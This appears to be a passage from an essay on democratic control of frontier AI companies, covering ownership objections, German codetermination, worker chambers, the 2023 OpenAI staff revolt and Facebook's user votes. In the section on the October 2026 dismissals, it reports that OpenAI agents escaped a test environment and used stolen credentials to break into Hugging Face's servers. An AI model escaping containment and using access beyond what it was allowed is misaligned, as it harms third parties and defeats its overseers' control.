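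The same is true of an ordinary election. The residents of Snohomish County had about 40 hours to learn and argue, while a user voting for a company director might spend a few minutes on it. The evidence so far therefore better supports letting a well-briefed sample of citizens set limits on risk than letting millions of users elect a board.

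## The objection from ownership rights

A citizens' assembly that set risk limits for an AI company would be deciding what other people may do with their own models, computers and money. Many people think the company's owners should decide this, however well informed the assembly is. González-Ricoy sets out a common version of the objection, which he calls the argument from capital supply. He applies it to workers, but it extends easily to the public:

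1. Only those who supply a firm's capital should govern it.
2. Workers supply labour and not capital, and the public doesn't supply capital either.
3. Therefore neither workers nor the public should govern the firm.

The second premise is only roughly true of AI companies, because many of their employees receive part of their pay in stock. But stock gives them votes as investors, in proportion to the shares they own, rather than one vote each. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise.

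González-Ricoy replies that the same premise once justified property and tax qualifications for voting. John Jay, the first chief justice of the United States, liked to say that "those who own the country ought to govern it", but few people would now agree with him.

A critic could reply that investors, unlike taxpayers, provide their money by choice, and many would keep it if the people spending it answered to somebody else. This is a good reason to give investors some protection, but a weaker reason to give them all the votes, since banks and bondholders also supply capital by choice and usually accept interest and a contract without votes.

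### Investors who have already given up control

The largest AI developers don't follow the first premise, that only capital entitles anyone to govern. Founders with extra votes and directors chosen to protect a mission already have far more control than their capital would give them. If the premise were true, these arrangements would be illegitimate.

A defender of ownership can easily answer that the investors knew the terms and bought anyway. But if the owners' consent is what matters, they could agree to let workers or the public govern a company, and that arrangement would be as legitimate as control by its founders. The objection would then apply only to schemes that a government imposes.

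In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) think investors should be wary even of arrangements they have accepted. They call the people who protect the mission at OpenAI and Anthropic "agents without principals", because these guardians can override investors but answer only to themselves. Critics usually complain that the guardians do too little, since founders, investors and staff with stock press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter think the guardians may also intervene too much and harm both the investors and the mission.

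Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about twenty years. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost more in market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

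The other example is OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. In a summary of their paper, Fried and Reiter write that 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and that some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. They think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. This case is harder to interpret because the directors may not have been trading profit for safety. Stokel-Walker notes that the events remain contested and that an independent review pointed to a breakdown in trust.

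Two failures are also too few to say how often guardians go wrong, and Ben & Jerry's managed two decades without a public dispute. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, as the paper discloses.)

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure as it stood in May 2026, before the company went public. A large enough majority of stockholders could abolish the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and admit that it makes the trustees less able to protect society, but they expect few companies to adopt guardians without a kill switch. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would do much good, because rivals would rush to take the profitable opportunities those companies turned down.

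Directors elected by workers or citizens would answer to their voters, so they would not be agents without principals, but they might still cost investors money. If companies rarely choose to have trustees whom investors cannot remove, they are unlikely to accept these directors voluntarily. Economic democracy at AI companies would therefore probably require a law, and its supporters could not then rely on investors' consent.

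### Founding a cooperative instead

Nozick thought supporters of workplace democracy did not need to override anyone's rights. In a passage that González-Ricoy quotes, he says that "persons may form their own democratically-run cooperative firms" by starting a business or buying an existing factory. Workers can also take over their employer if it goes bankrupt, or try to buy a majority of its voting shares.

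This advice is hard to follow in frontier AI. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal 2024) cites estimates that Google's original Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models build, cost about $900 to train, while Google's best model of 2023 cost about $190 million, or $630 million with staff pay included. A few engineers could have paid $900 themselves, but to build the 2023 model they would have needed investors, who usually want control.

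Governments could make cooperatives easier to start through legal advice, tax breaks or subsidies, none of which would override an owner's rights. But González-Ricoy points out that a government that spent public money on democratic firms would still have to explain why it favoured them over others.

The public could take Nozick's advice too, by paying for its own laboratory. Furendal mentions the Apollo programme as evidence that governments can afford research on this scale when they have the political will. Citizens would then control one laboratory's models, but they would be no safer from other laboratories' models. Public ownership of one laboratory therefore wouldn't answer a bystander who objects to the danger of another's release.

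### Property as a moral right or a convention

Narveson has a more basic objection to compulsory schemes. According to Mayer, he holds that people's moral right to private property outweighs any right to a vote at work. If he is right, a law giving workers or the public control of a company they had not bought would wrong its owners even if most voters supported it. This objection is easiest to sympathise with when the company is small. Someone who spent ten years saving for a bakery, for example, could reasonably resent a law that let the neighbours choose its manager.

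Even a strong right to property has limits. Nozick observed that owning a knife does not entitle someone to leave it in another person's chest. A libertarian can likewise say that owning a model does not entitle a company to put strangers' lives at risk. This limit gives outsiders a stronger objection than workers, because having an unelected boss does not by itself injure anyone or damage their property. But it supports banning the dangerous act or compensating people afterwards, not giving outsiders a vote in the company.

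Dahl, by contrast, regarded corporate ownership as a convention and not a moral right. Limited liability supports his view. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much the company owes, because governments chose to give them this protection. A person could be free to work, trade and save without it. Furendal adds that the law already limits ownership, since taxes give the state part of the profits and safety rules forbid some uses of a factory's machines.

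If ownership is a convention, a democracy may revise it in favour of workers, outsiders or both. Dahl's reply therefore answers the ownership objection for both groups, but it doesn't show that either has a claim to control. He thought employees had such a claim because the firm governs them. Outsiders would need a different argument, such as a claim not to have catastrophic risks imposed on them without a say.

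People can also have a fair complaint when a convention changes. Suppose a nurse put her savings into shares under the present rules, and voters then cancelled half of them. She could object that she had relied on the law, even if she had no natural right to the shares. Her complaint is a reason for gradual change or compensation, but not for keeping the rules forever.

### Authority over things and over people

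Dahl and Narveson both assume that workplace democracy would reduce owners' property rights. The philosopher Christopher McMahon, whom Mayer quotes, denies this. He argues that ownership lets people keep others away from their things and veto any use of them, but "it is not a right to command labor". If you own a lathe, you can forbid me to touch it, but owning it does not entitle you to order me to make table legs.

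Mayer concludes that workers could govern their firms without taking anyone's property. They would lease machines and borrow money at interest instead of being hired by investors. Owners who disliked the terms could leave their machines idle. Mayer thinks a law requiring this arrangement would mainly take a right from workers, who could no longer trade away their votes. Many might not miss that right, just as few people regret that they cannot legally sell themselves into slavery.

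Ellerman's view that managers' authority comes from the employment contract leads to a similar conclusion. His disagreement with Dahl was narrow. In the introduction to his *Review of Dahl's Preface to Economic Democracy*, he notes that Dahl had credited his unpublished papers, and quotes an economist who heard Dahl lecture in 1981 and thought Dahl's ideal was a country full of "Ellerman type co-ops".

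Authority over workers belongs to the firm that employs them, which need not be the firm that owns the equipment they use. If a company leases its data centre to another firm, it still owns every machine in the building, but the other firm hires the engineers, gives them instructions and owns what they produce. Ellerman also argues that nobody can hand over responsibility for their own actions by signing an employment contract. If an engineer broke the law on a manager's orders, a court could hold both of them responsible.

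McMahon and Ellerman have good answers to the claim that owning the equipment gives someone authority over the workers who use it. In frontier AI, however, the owners would still have much bargaining power. A developer needs huge numbers of expensive chips, and their owners could refuse to lease them unless they could choose the chief executive. Engineers who rejected that condition would avoid working under unelected managers, but they would have no chips to train a model on.

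Neither reply helps outsiders, because the company gives them no orders and has no employment contract with them. When it releases a model, it is using something it owns, and McMahon accepts that owners control how others use their things. Outsiders who want a veto over releases are asking for part of that control. To justify the veto, they need either Dahl's view that a democracy may redefine ownership or the principle that nobody may use their property to endanger others.

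### What the public contributed

The capital-supply argument also assumes that the public gave AI companies nothing that could earn the public control. But the companies train their models on writing, pictures and records of behaviour produced by vast numbers of people, most of whom the companies did not pay. If contributing to a firm earns a right to govern it, the public may have earned that right.

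Furendal begins his discussion of this claim with people who made something on purpose, such as Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist who uploaded many fantasy pictures with long descriptions. Image generators learned to imitate his style so well that users noticed. A company could pay someone like him for a licence, much as Adobe paid people for short videos of everyday actions such as opening a door.

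Licences work less well for the data that everyone leaves online. One person's data is worth almost nothing by itself, and most people who sell theirs through specialist companies earn between $5 and $15 a month. Many people also accepted websites' terms long before they had heard of training data. When Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, sold AI developers access to its users' answers, some users complained. The company pointed to a clause in its terms that made the answers its property.

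Furendal therefore suggests treating the data as a digital commons, a shared resource that includes most digitized human culture. On this view, AI companies have done something like fencing off common land. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Paine argued that people deserved compensation for losing access to land that had belonged to everyone, and proposed a payment to each person at the age of 21. AI companies might owe the public similar compensation.

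A sceptic would say that fencing off land keeps other people out, whereas copying a website leaves it there for the next company. Furendal gives the sceptic a better comparison, a hydroelectric plant on a stream that keeps flowing. He replies that the first companies had a unique chance to collect good human writing cheaply, before AI text filled the internet and weakened the news sites that pay for such writing. He also worried that training on AI output would make later models worse. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so that problem has held developers back less than he feared. The public could still complain that the companies took a valuable resource without paying for it.

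Even if this complaint succeeds, Furendal thinks it justifies fair payment but doesn't by itself justify a change of ownership. A basic income or a grant like Paine's could compensate people without giving them a vote in any company. The same applies to public research. Universities built most of the notable AI models until the mid-2010s, and private laboratories still draw on taxpayer-funded work. Taxpayers may deserve some of the proceeds, but a government doesn't usually gain control of every firm that benefits from its research.

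A supporter of economic democracy could reply that if the public's contribution earns only payment, it isn't obvious why the investors' contribution should earn control. Investors can answer that they bargained for their votes and risked their own money. The public made no such bargain, mainly because nobody offered it one. People who owned a commons could have refused access or set conditions, for example that no company use their data to build a dangerous model. The commons argument may therefore support slightly more than payment, though a right to set conditions on data use is much weaker than a right to elect directors.

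Furendal describes a democratically controlled Citizens' Fund, into which companies would have to pay some of their profits as shares. He thinks people might object less to a fund that collected dividends as a part-owner than to a tax, which many see as confiscation. The fund could collect dividends on non-voting shares.

Furendal's reasons for public control are separate from the argument about data. He and Erman object to the lack of public authorisation, and he also worries that the companies could become powerful enough to undermine the governments that regulate them. He finds the case for collective ownership most compelling when it rests on this danger, because sharing out the profits would leave the companies just as powerful. The danger would be the same if a company had paid for all its training data.

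### The German judgment of 1979

Courts have had to decide how much control a legislature may take away from shareholders. In 1976 Germany passed a law giving workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 employees. These boards approve major decisions and oversee managers. Companies and employers' associations argued that the law violated the constitution, partly because it interfered with shareholders' property. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (1979), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, rejected their complaints.

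Article 14 of the German constitution protects property but lets the law define its content and limits. Under the same article, property entails obligations, and its use should also serve the public good. 吉森 (Yoshimori), in *ドイツ共同決定制度と所有権の社会的責任*, a Japanese study of how codetermination became law, identifies this clause as an important ground for the judgment. According to a summary from the legal publisher Haufe, the court also took the view that the legislature may choose any economic policy it considers appropriate, provided it respects basic rights.

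The court gave the strongest protection to property that secures a person's freedom. It gave the legislature more power to regulate property with a wider social function, such as shares in a large company. Shareholders need employees' cooperation to make use of their shares, and their decisions as owners can affect employees' livelihoods.

The judgment has limits as a precedent. The court stressed that the law had not created parity between workers and shareholders, either formally or in practice. As González-Ricoy explains, the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who can break a tie, so the owners keep the final say. The court expressly left open whether other forms of codetermination would be constitutional. A worker majority or directors chosen by the public would therefore have needed a new decision. The point about social function might support the case for public directors, since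 an AI company's decisions affect so many people besides its shareholders, but the point about employees' cooperation would not.

### A tax or a taking in the United States

The American constitution has no clause stating that property entails obligations. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, but the government owes no compensation for an ordinary tax. If Congress made AI companies give stock to a public fund, their right to compensation could depend on whether judges saw the law as a tax or a taking.

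Supporters could argue that if a government may collect a fifth of a company's profits in cash, it may also accept payment in shares. Opponents could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a programme that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government was a taking that required compensation.

Shares differ from raisins because a company can create new ones. Suppose a company with 80 shares issued 20 more to a public fund. The old shareholders would keep all their shares, but these would represent 80% of the company instead of 100%. A court might regard this as an indirect seizure of a fifth of their property, or as the kind of dilution that shareholders always risk. Calling the transfer a tax could create another problem. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax other than an income tax among the states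 by population, and lawyers disagree about whether a tax on owning shares would be direct.

Shareholders' votes might be easier to reassign by law than their profits. State law already sets many of the rules for electing directors, and American courts are usually reluctant to treat a regulation as a taking just because it makes property less valuable. A law letting workers or the public elect some directors would not directly take anyone's dividends. Shareholders could still argue that control is worth money, since buyers often pay extra for a majority of a company's shares.

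If a court ordered compensation, the effect would depend on the scheme's purpose. A fund meant to share out AI profits would achieve little if the public had to pay full market price for its stock. But a scheme meant to give the public a veto over dangerous releases could compensate shareholders for their loss and still serve its purpose.

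## Worker representation

German law gives workers in large companies much more power than American workers have, although Germany's Constitutional Court stressed when it upheld the law in 1979 that shareholders kept the final say. Hayden and Bodie (2025), in *A Democratic Participation Model for Corporate Governance*, point out that American state laws let only shareholders elect directors. Thirty states allow directors to consider other groups' needs in certain decisions, but those groups can do nothing if the directors ignore them.

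### A 20-seat vote in Germany

In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the managers who run the business. In the largest companies the board has 20 seats, ten of them for the workers' side. Three of those ten go to trade union representatives and at least one to a senior manager.

The supervisory board can't run the company, but it can require managers to get its approval for certain decisions. Suppose an AI company's board requires approval for major model releases, and all ten shareholder directors vote for a release while all ten worker directors vote against it. If a second vote also ties, the chair gets an extra vote and the release passes 11 to 10. The chair usually comes from the shareholders' side, because the shareholder directors choose the chair if two-thirds of the board can't agree on one.

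The workers' directors can block the release 11 to 9 if they stay united and persuade one shareholder director. If the senior manager on their side votes with the shareholders, they lose without a tie-break. Even if they win, management can ask the shareholders' meeting to approve the release by a three-quarters majority. Codetermination therefore gives workers early information, and some bargaining power when the shareholders' side is divided, but no veto.

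### Two chambers instead of one board

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025) compares a company governed only by shareholders to a Britain with a House of Lords and no House of Commons. She proposes two chambers, one for investors' representatives and one for workers' representatives. The chambers would elect the top managers together, and a major strategic decision would need a majority in each, which would give workers a veto.

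With ten representatives on each side, the same votes can have quite different results under the two designs:

| Proposal | Investors' side | Workers' side | German board | Two chambers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model | 10 for | 10 against | Passes on the chair's extra vote | Fails |
| Release a model | 10 for | 4 for, 6 against | Passes 14 to 6 | Fails |
| Make every future release need approval | 1 for, 9 against | 10 for | Passes 11 to 9 | Fails |

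The second chamber in Ferreras's design lets workers stop releases that would go ahead under a German board, but it also makes it harder for them to introduce a new safeguard. On a German board, a united workers' side needs only one shareholder director to agree, while in the two-chamber firm it needs six of the investors' ten representatives. The company would also need a rule for what happens when the chambers can't agree on a chief executive.

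Ferreras presents this as a compromise. Worker cooperatives already exist as a legal form, but turning today's corporations into cooperatives would be a major overhaul, and she thinks shareholders are too powerful for anyone to abolish them soon.

### Ferreras's argument for AI companies

Ferreras thinks AI companies need this design because they keep revising both what they are trying to build and how they build it, so a rule written for one model may not fit the next. With cars, a regulator knows what the product is for and can require seat belts. She concludes that critics need to be present each time an AI company makes a decision, with enough power to affect it.

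She next argues that people inside the company know more than regulators and learn it sooner. A regulator who acts before understanding a new model may block useful work, but one who waits may depend on the company's own account of the danger. The company may also have moved on to something else by the time a rule takes effect.

Ferreras considers whistleblower protection a weak substitute for a vote. She quotes an open letter in which current and former AI workers complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. A company can also counteract legal protection by offering departing staff generous payments for their silence. And a representative with a veto could block a decision, whereas whistleblowers often speak up after it has been made and risk losing their jobs.

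These are good reasons to want somebody inside the company who sees the evidence early and can act on it, but they don't show that this person has to represent the workers. An outside inspector with an employee's access might see the same test results, though inspectors probably need employees to tell them where to look.

Ferreras also argues that workers hold the ethical concerns that society wants AI developers to take into account. This would explain why workers in particular should have the veto, but it is a prediction about how they would use it. No frontier AI developer has given its workforce a veto, so the best available evidence is what AI workers have done without one.

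### The staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". The Sun Journal reported that one signatory was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier. Stokel-Walker writes that investors also put huge pressure on the board. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

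The employees had several possible motives. The board had told them little about why it fired Altman, and many presumably trusted him. They also had money at stake, since investors had valued the company at $86 billion in October (Fortune, 2023). DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which summarises reporting by Business Insider, says that this valuation would have let employees cash in some of their stock options and that staff did not actually want to join Microsoft. This second-hand account can't show how many people signed for financial reasons.

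If OpenAI had been a two-chamber firm in 2023, Sam Altman would probably have kept his job without staff having to threaten to quit. About 97% of them signed the letter making that threat, so a workers' chamber would almost certainly have refused to replace him.

German rules would have given the staff less power. OpenAI was too small for equal representation, and in German companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board. Two worker directors on a board of six could not have outvoted four colleagues who wanted to remove Altman. But they would have heard the case against him and could have warned the others how the staff would react. The board might then have explained itself better or decided not to remove him.

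The revolt complicates Ferreras's argument because the employees used their power against directors whose job was to protect OpenAI's mission from commercial pressure. The independent review found that safety concerns had not prompted the dismissal, which makes the revolt a weaker example of staff choosing growth over caution.

### Employees who asked for a slowdown

By the summer of 2026, many AI workers were publicly asking for more caution. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition from late July, employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The programmer Simon Willison reports that 1,324 employees signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make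 AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories were OpenAI employees.

Some employees went further on 23 September, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, and then require federal approval before a company deployed an advanced system.

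Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) reports that some current employees at AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and that nobody should gamble on which. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of staying on the present course.

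Votes inside the companies would not have changed the bill's chances much, because Congress decides whether it passes. Worker representatives could have pressed their companies to endorse it. With a veto, they could also have stopped their company from trying to build superintelligence. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view in the industry that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage. Workers who vetoed a project would face the same problem as their managers, since a rival might build the system anyway. Their veto would be more useful if workers at the other large developers also had one and were willing to use it.

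Nearly a thousand people signed the letter described in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, which urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google's parent company employs well over 100,000 people, so the signatories were a small part of the workforce, and nobody knows what most of the others thought. A petition can't distinguish employees who disagree from those who are afraid to sign, whereas a workplace ballot would at least have shown how many agreed.

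Google is also a difficult case for the argument from inside knowledge. If everyone at its parent company, Alphabet, could vote, people who sell advertising or maintain maps would greatly outnumber the researchers at Google DeepMind, and most voters would know little more about an unreleased model than the public does. A separate chamber for DeepMind's staff would fit Ferreras's reasoning better, though Alphabet would still control the budget.

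### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

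OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also told the reporter Emily Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It has not said publicly what each researcher did.

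The researchers give a very different account. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues say that the executive had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she reported within minutes that she had accidentally opened a sensitive message.

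Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny leaking information to the press about a new and supposedly less monitorable model design. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

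Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing OpenAI's evidence. A workers' vote probably would not have prevented the dismissals, because managers handle ordinary dismissals in German companies and the veto Ferreras proposes covers only major strategic decisions.

Elected representatives could have read the investigation in confidence and told OpenAI's staff whether it justified the dismissals. This would have helped the company if its account was accurate, and it would have made an unfair dismissal harder to hide. The representatives would themselves need protection from dismissal. Germany has a more direct safeguard in its works councils, which employees elect separately from the supervisory board. An employer must give the council its reasons before dismissing anyone the council represents.

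The episode gives some support to Ferreras's doubts about whistleblower protection. The researchers don't describe themselves as whistleblowers. They say they were doing their jobs while the company was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation, so a law that protects people who report wrongdoing to the authorities might not cover them. They addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, whose members staff cannot elect or remove.

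### Staff who own valuable shares

The main objection to giving AI workers more power is that many of them would lose money by being cautious. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $4 million, and delaying a model by six months would reduce their value by 10%. The delay would cost her $400,000, and most of the people it protected would be strangers. Workers at a car factory may also put their jobs ahead of the public interest, but few would lose that much over a single product.

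*Pacing the Frontier* is evidence against a simple version of this objection. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the people asking for help with a slowdown included senior executives, who tend to own more stock than most employees. Owning shares evidently doesn't stop everyone from supporting caution. But signing requires little sacrifice, and a slowdown that applied to every company would leave their competitive positions roughly unchanged. A workforce voting to delay its own model while a rival went ahead would be much better evidence.

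Another reply is that many current decision-makers have the same conflict of interest on a larger scale, since founders usually own far more stock than employees. If every employee had one vote, a recent recruit with few shares would have as much say as an early engineer with a fortune in stock. Staff are therefore no worse than founders at judging risk, though they may still judge it badly.

A company could require worker representatives to sell their shares, though the employees who elected them would still own theirs. It could also pay everyone in cash, which would be expensive and probably unpopular. Even then, some employees might favour speed for other reasons. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee quoted in Common Dreams, says developers persist partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe less responsible companies would otherwise win the race. An employee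 who sincerely believes this could vote for a quick release without owning any shares.

How much the conflict of interest matters depends on which powers the workers have. On Anthropic's present board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose four directors and stockholders choose three. If seven worker-elected directors joined, the trust's directors would lose their majority. The workers' and stockholders' directors could then together approve a release by ten votes to four, over the objections of the trust's directors.

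A veto over releases carries less of this risk than board seats do, because employees who wanted a higher share price could decline to use the veto but could not use it to force a release. The risk also applies to the other half of Ferreras's design, because workers who help choose the chief executive can favour someone who promises growth.

### Contractors and automation

Both designs leave out many of the people whose work goes into a model. Data labellers often work for a contractor, so in Germany they would normally count as part of the contractor's workforce, not the AI developer's. German law makes an exception for agency workers, who can vote in the company that directs their work if their placement lasts longer than three months. A developer that sets labellers' tasks and pace has similar control over them, even if they work elsewhere. But even if the exception covered labellers,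 many would fall outside the law because they live abroad. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that Germany could exclude a company's employees in other member states from these elections.

Hayden and Bodie propose a general test for giving groups besides shareholders a vote. The group must have a strong enough interest in the company, and there must be an accurate and manageable way to identify who has that interest. For labellers, hours worked might be a reasonable measure. Someone who had spent most of the past year on one developer's projects would qualify, while someone who had done an afternoon's work for each of five would not.

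If a developer had 5,000 employees and 20,000 qualifying labellers, giving each person one vote would let the labellers control the workers' chamber. Separate seats for the two groups would avoid this. Labellers might view risk differently from employees, since they rarely own the company's stock. But they depend on the company for work, so they too could have a reason to favour growth.

Automation could weaken the case for worker representation but make a formal vote more valuable to the workers who remain. OpenAI's employees won in 2023 because the company could not replace them. If AI systems could do most of their work, a threat to quit would be much weaker, while a legal veto would be as strong as before. The remaining workers would still have to obey managers, so Dahl's argument would still apply to them.

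Workers' power over releases would be harder to defend. Ferreras wants workers to have a veto because they understand the product, but people who mostly supervise AI systems may understand less of how those systems build the next model. A chamber elected by 200 people would also be a narrow group to hold a veto over releases that affect millions. Counting AI agents as workers would not help, at least while managers can tell them how to vote.

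German law ties workers' seats on a company's supervisory board to its number of employees, so automation would reduce workers' power. If a company shrank from 3,000 employees to 400, its workers would go from electing half the board to electing none of it, even if revenue had grown tenfold. Legislators could base the threshold on revenue or computing power instead. Workers would then keep their seats, but a shrinking number of people would have a say over a growing company.

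## User representation

A company that automates most of its own work can still gain users. Landemore reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than a billion monthly users by June. OpenAI's managers don't give these users orders, as they do employees, but the users chose to deal with the company, which the rest of the public did not. Any argument for giving them a say as users has to be based on that relationship.

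### Dependence, rules and data

A lonely person who talks to a model every evening can depend on it as much as a business that has built a product on it, and both may lose a lot when the AI company changes the model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) discusses which decisions companies should hand to a democratic process, such as major changes to models that many people depend on economically or emotionally.

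Companies also make rules for their users. In a 2009 blog post, Mark Zuckerberg called Facebook's terms "the governing document" for how everyone in the world used the service (quoted in FindLaw, 2009). Users also supply data that the rest of the public does not, namely their conversations with the product. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who contribute data typically have no real influence over the system.

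Most users can easily switch to a rival, which addresses many complaints about rules, at least while rivals' rules differ. Switching helps less with dependence, and Ovadya and colleagues add that it is hard when a company has built its model into a device or another product. It also does little about data, because users who leave can't easily take back conversations the company has already used for training.

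Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, since medicine, finance and the courts increasingly rely on it. That may be a reason to give the public a say, but it gives ChatGPT's users no special claim against OpenAI, because it also applies to people who have never opened an account, such as some patients whose hospitals use AI. Users' own claim is narrower, and is strongest over the terms they must accept, the use of their data and changes to models they rely on.

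### Facebook's votes, 2009 to 2012

Facebook once let its users vote on two of these subjects, its terms and its use of their data. In February 2009 it changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information after they left, but backed down when users protested. Facebook (2009) then announced that users could comment and vote on its governing documents, though not on its products. According to Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, a proposed change went to a vote if it attracted 7,000 comments. The result was binding only if 30% of active users voted, counting anyone who had logged in during the previous thirty days as active.

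Facebook held three votes:

| | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 0.32% | About 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 0.04% | 87% against the changes | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 0.06% | 88% against the changes | Adopted them |

The 2009 turnout comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), and the June 2012 count comes from the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*.

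The December ballot included a proposal to end the voting. Schrage (2012) gave the company's reasons in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*: the comment trigger had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, and Facebook now had over a billion users, public shareholders and regulators around the world to answer to. The result needed about 300 million votes to be binding, according to ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012). There were 589,141 votes to keep the old documents and 79,731 for the new ones.

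Most users probably didn't care much about the vote, but some didn't know about it. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, says Facebook told people through emails and their news feeds. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around the final vote and found users complaining that the notice had gone to a spam folder, or that they saw it a day too late. People who comment on a governance page are unusual, so the comments can't show how many of the billion users missed the notice. During the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook had shown millions of people messages that made them more likely to vote, but it did nothing comparable for its own ballots. Still, no reminder could have raised turnout in December 2012 enough to reach the quorum, which would have taken more than 400 times as many votes.

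The quorum was badly designed. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* points out that as the site grew, the 7,000 comments needed to trigger a vote became easier to reach, while the quorum of 30% of users became harder. The number of votes needed rose from about 60 million to more than 300 million in under four years. When a vote missed the quorum, the decision went back to Facebook, so users who didn't vote in effect supported the company. Users also had to accept or reject the proposed changes as a package. In December 2012, someone who liked the new message filters but wanted to keep user voting could not choose both.

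Five Cambridge computer scientists predicted much of this before the first vote. In *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme* (Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues, 2009), they called the scheme "democracy theatre" and thought the quorum was probably unrealistic. They warned that Facebook would choose the options, the timing and how prominently to advertise the ballot. Facebook had published its proposed terms in five languages, though the site was available in 53. They also feared that Facebook would count long-abandoned accounts as active, but its thirty-day rule prevented this.

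The company's discretion mattered most when a vote missed the quorum. The 2009 vote also missed it, but the result suited Facebook, which adopted the documents anyway. Facebook also said it would consider lowering the threshold, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. But the threshold was still 30% in 2012, when the company set aside two results that went against it. Users' comments led to some clearer wording on privacy, but the protests of February 2009 changed more than any vote did. This somewhat supports people who trust exit over voting. Bonneau and colleagues thought only bad publicity that might drive users away truly influenced Facebook.

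### What AI developers tried first

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution (a list of principles for training a model). Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, but the organisers accepted only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because in a pilot others had submitted off-topic statements.

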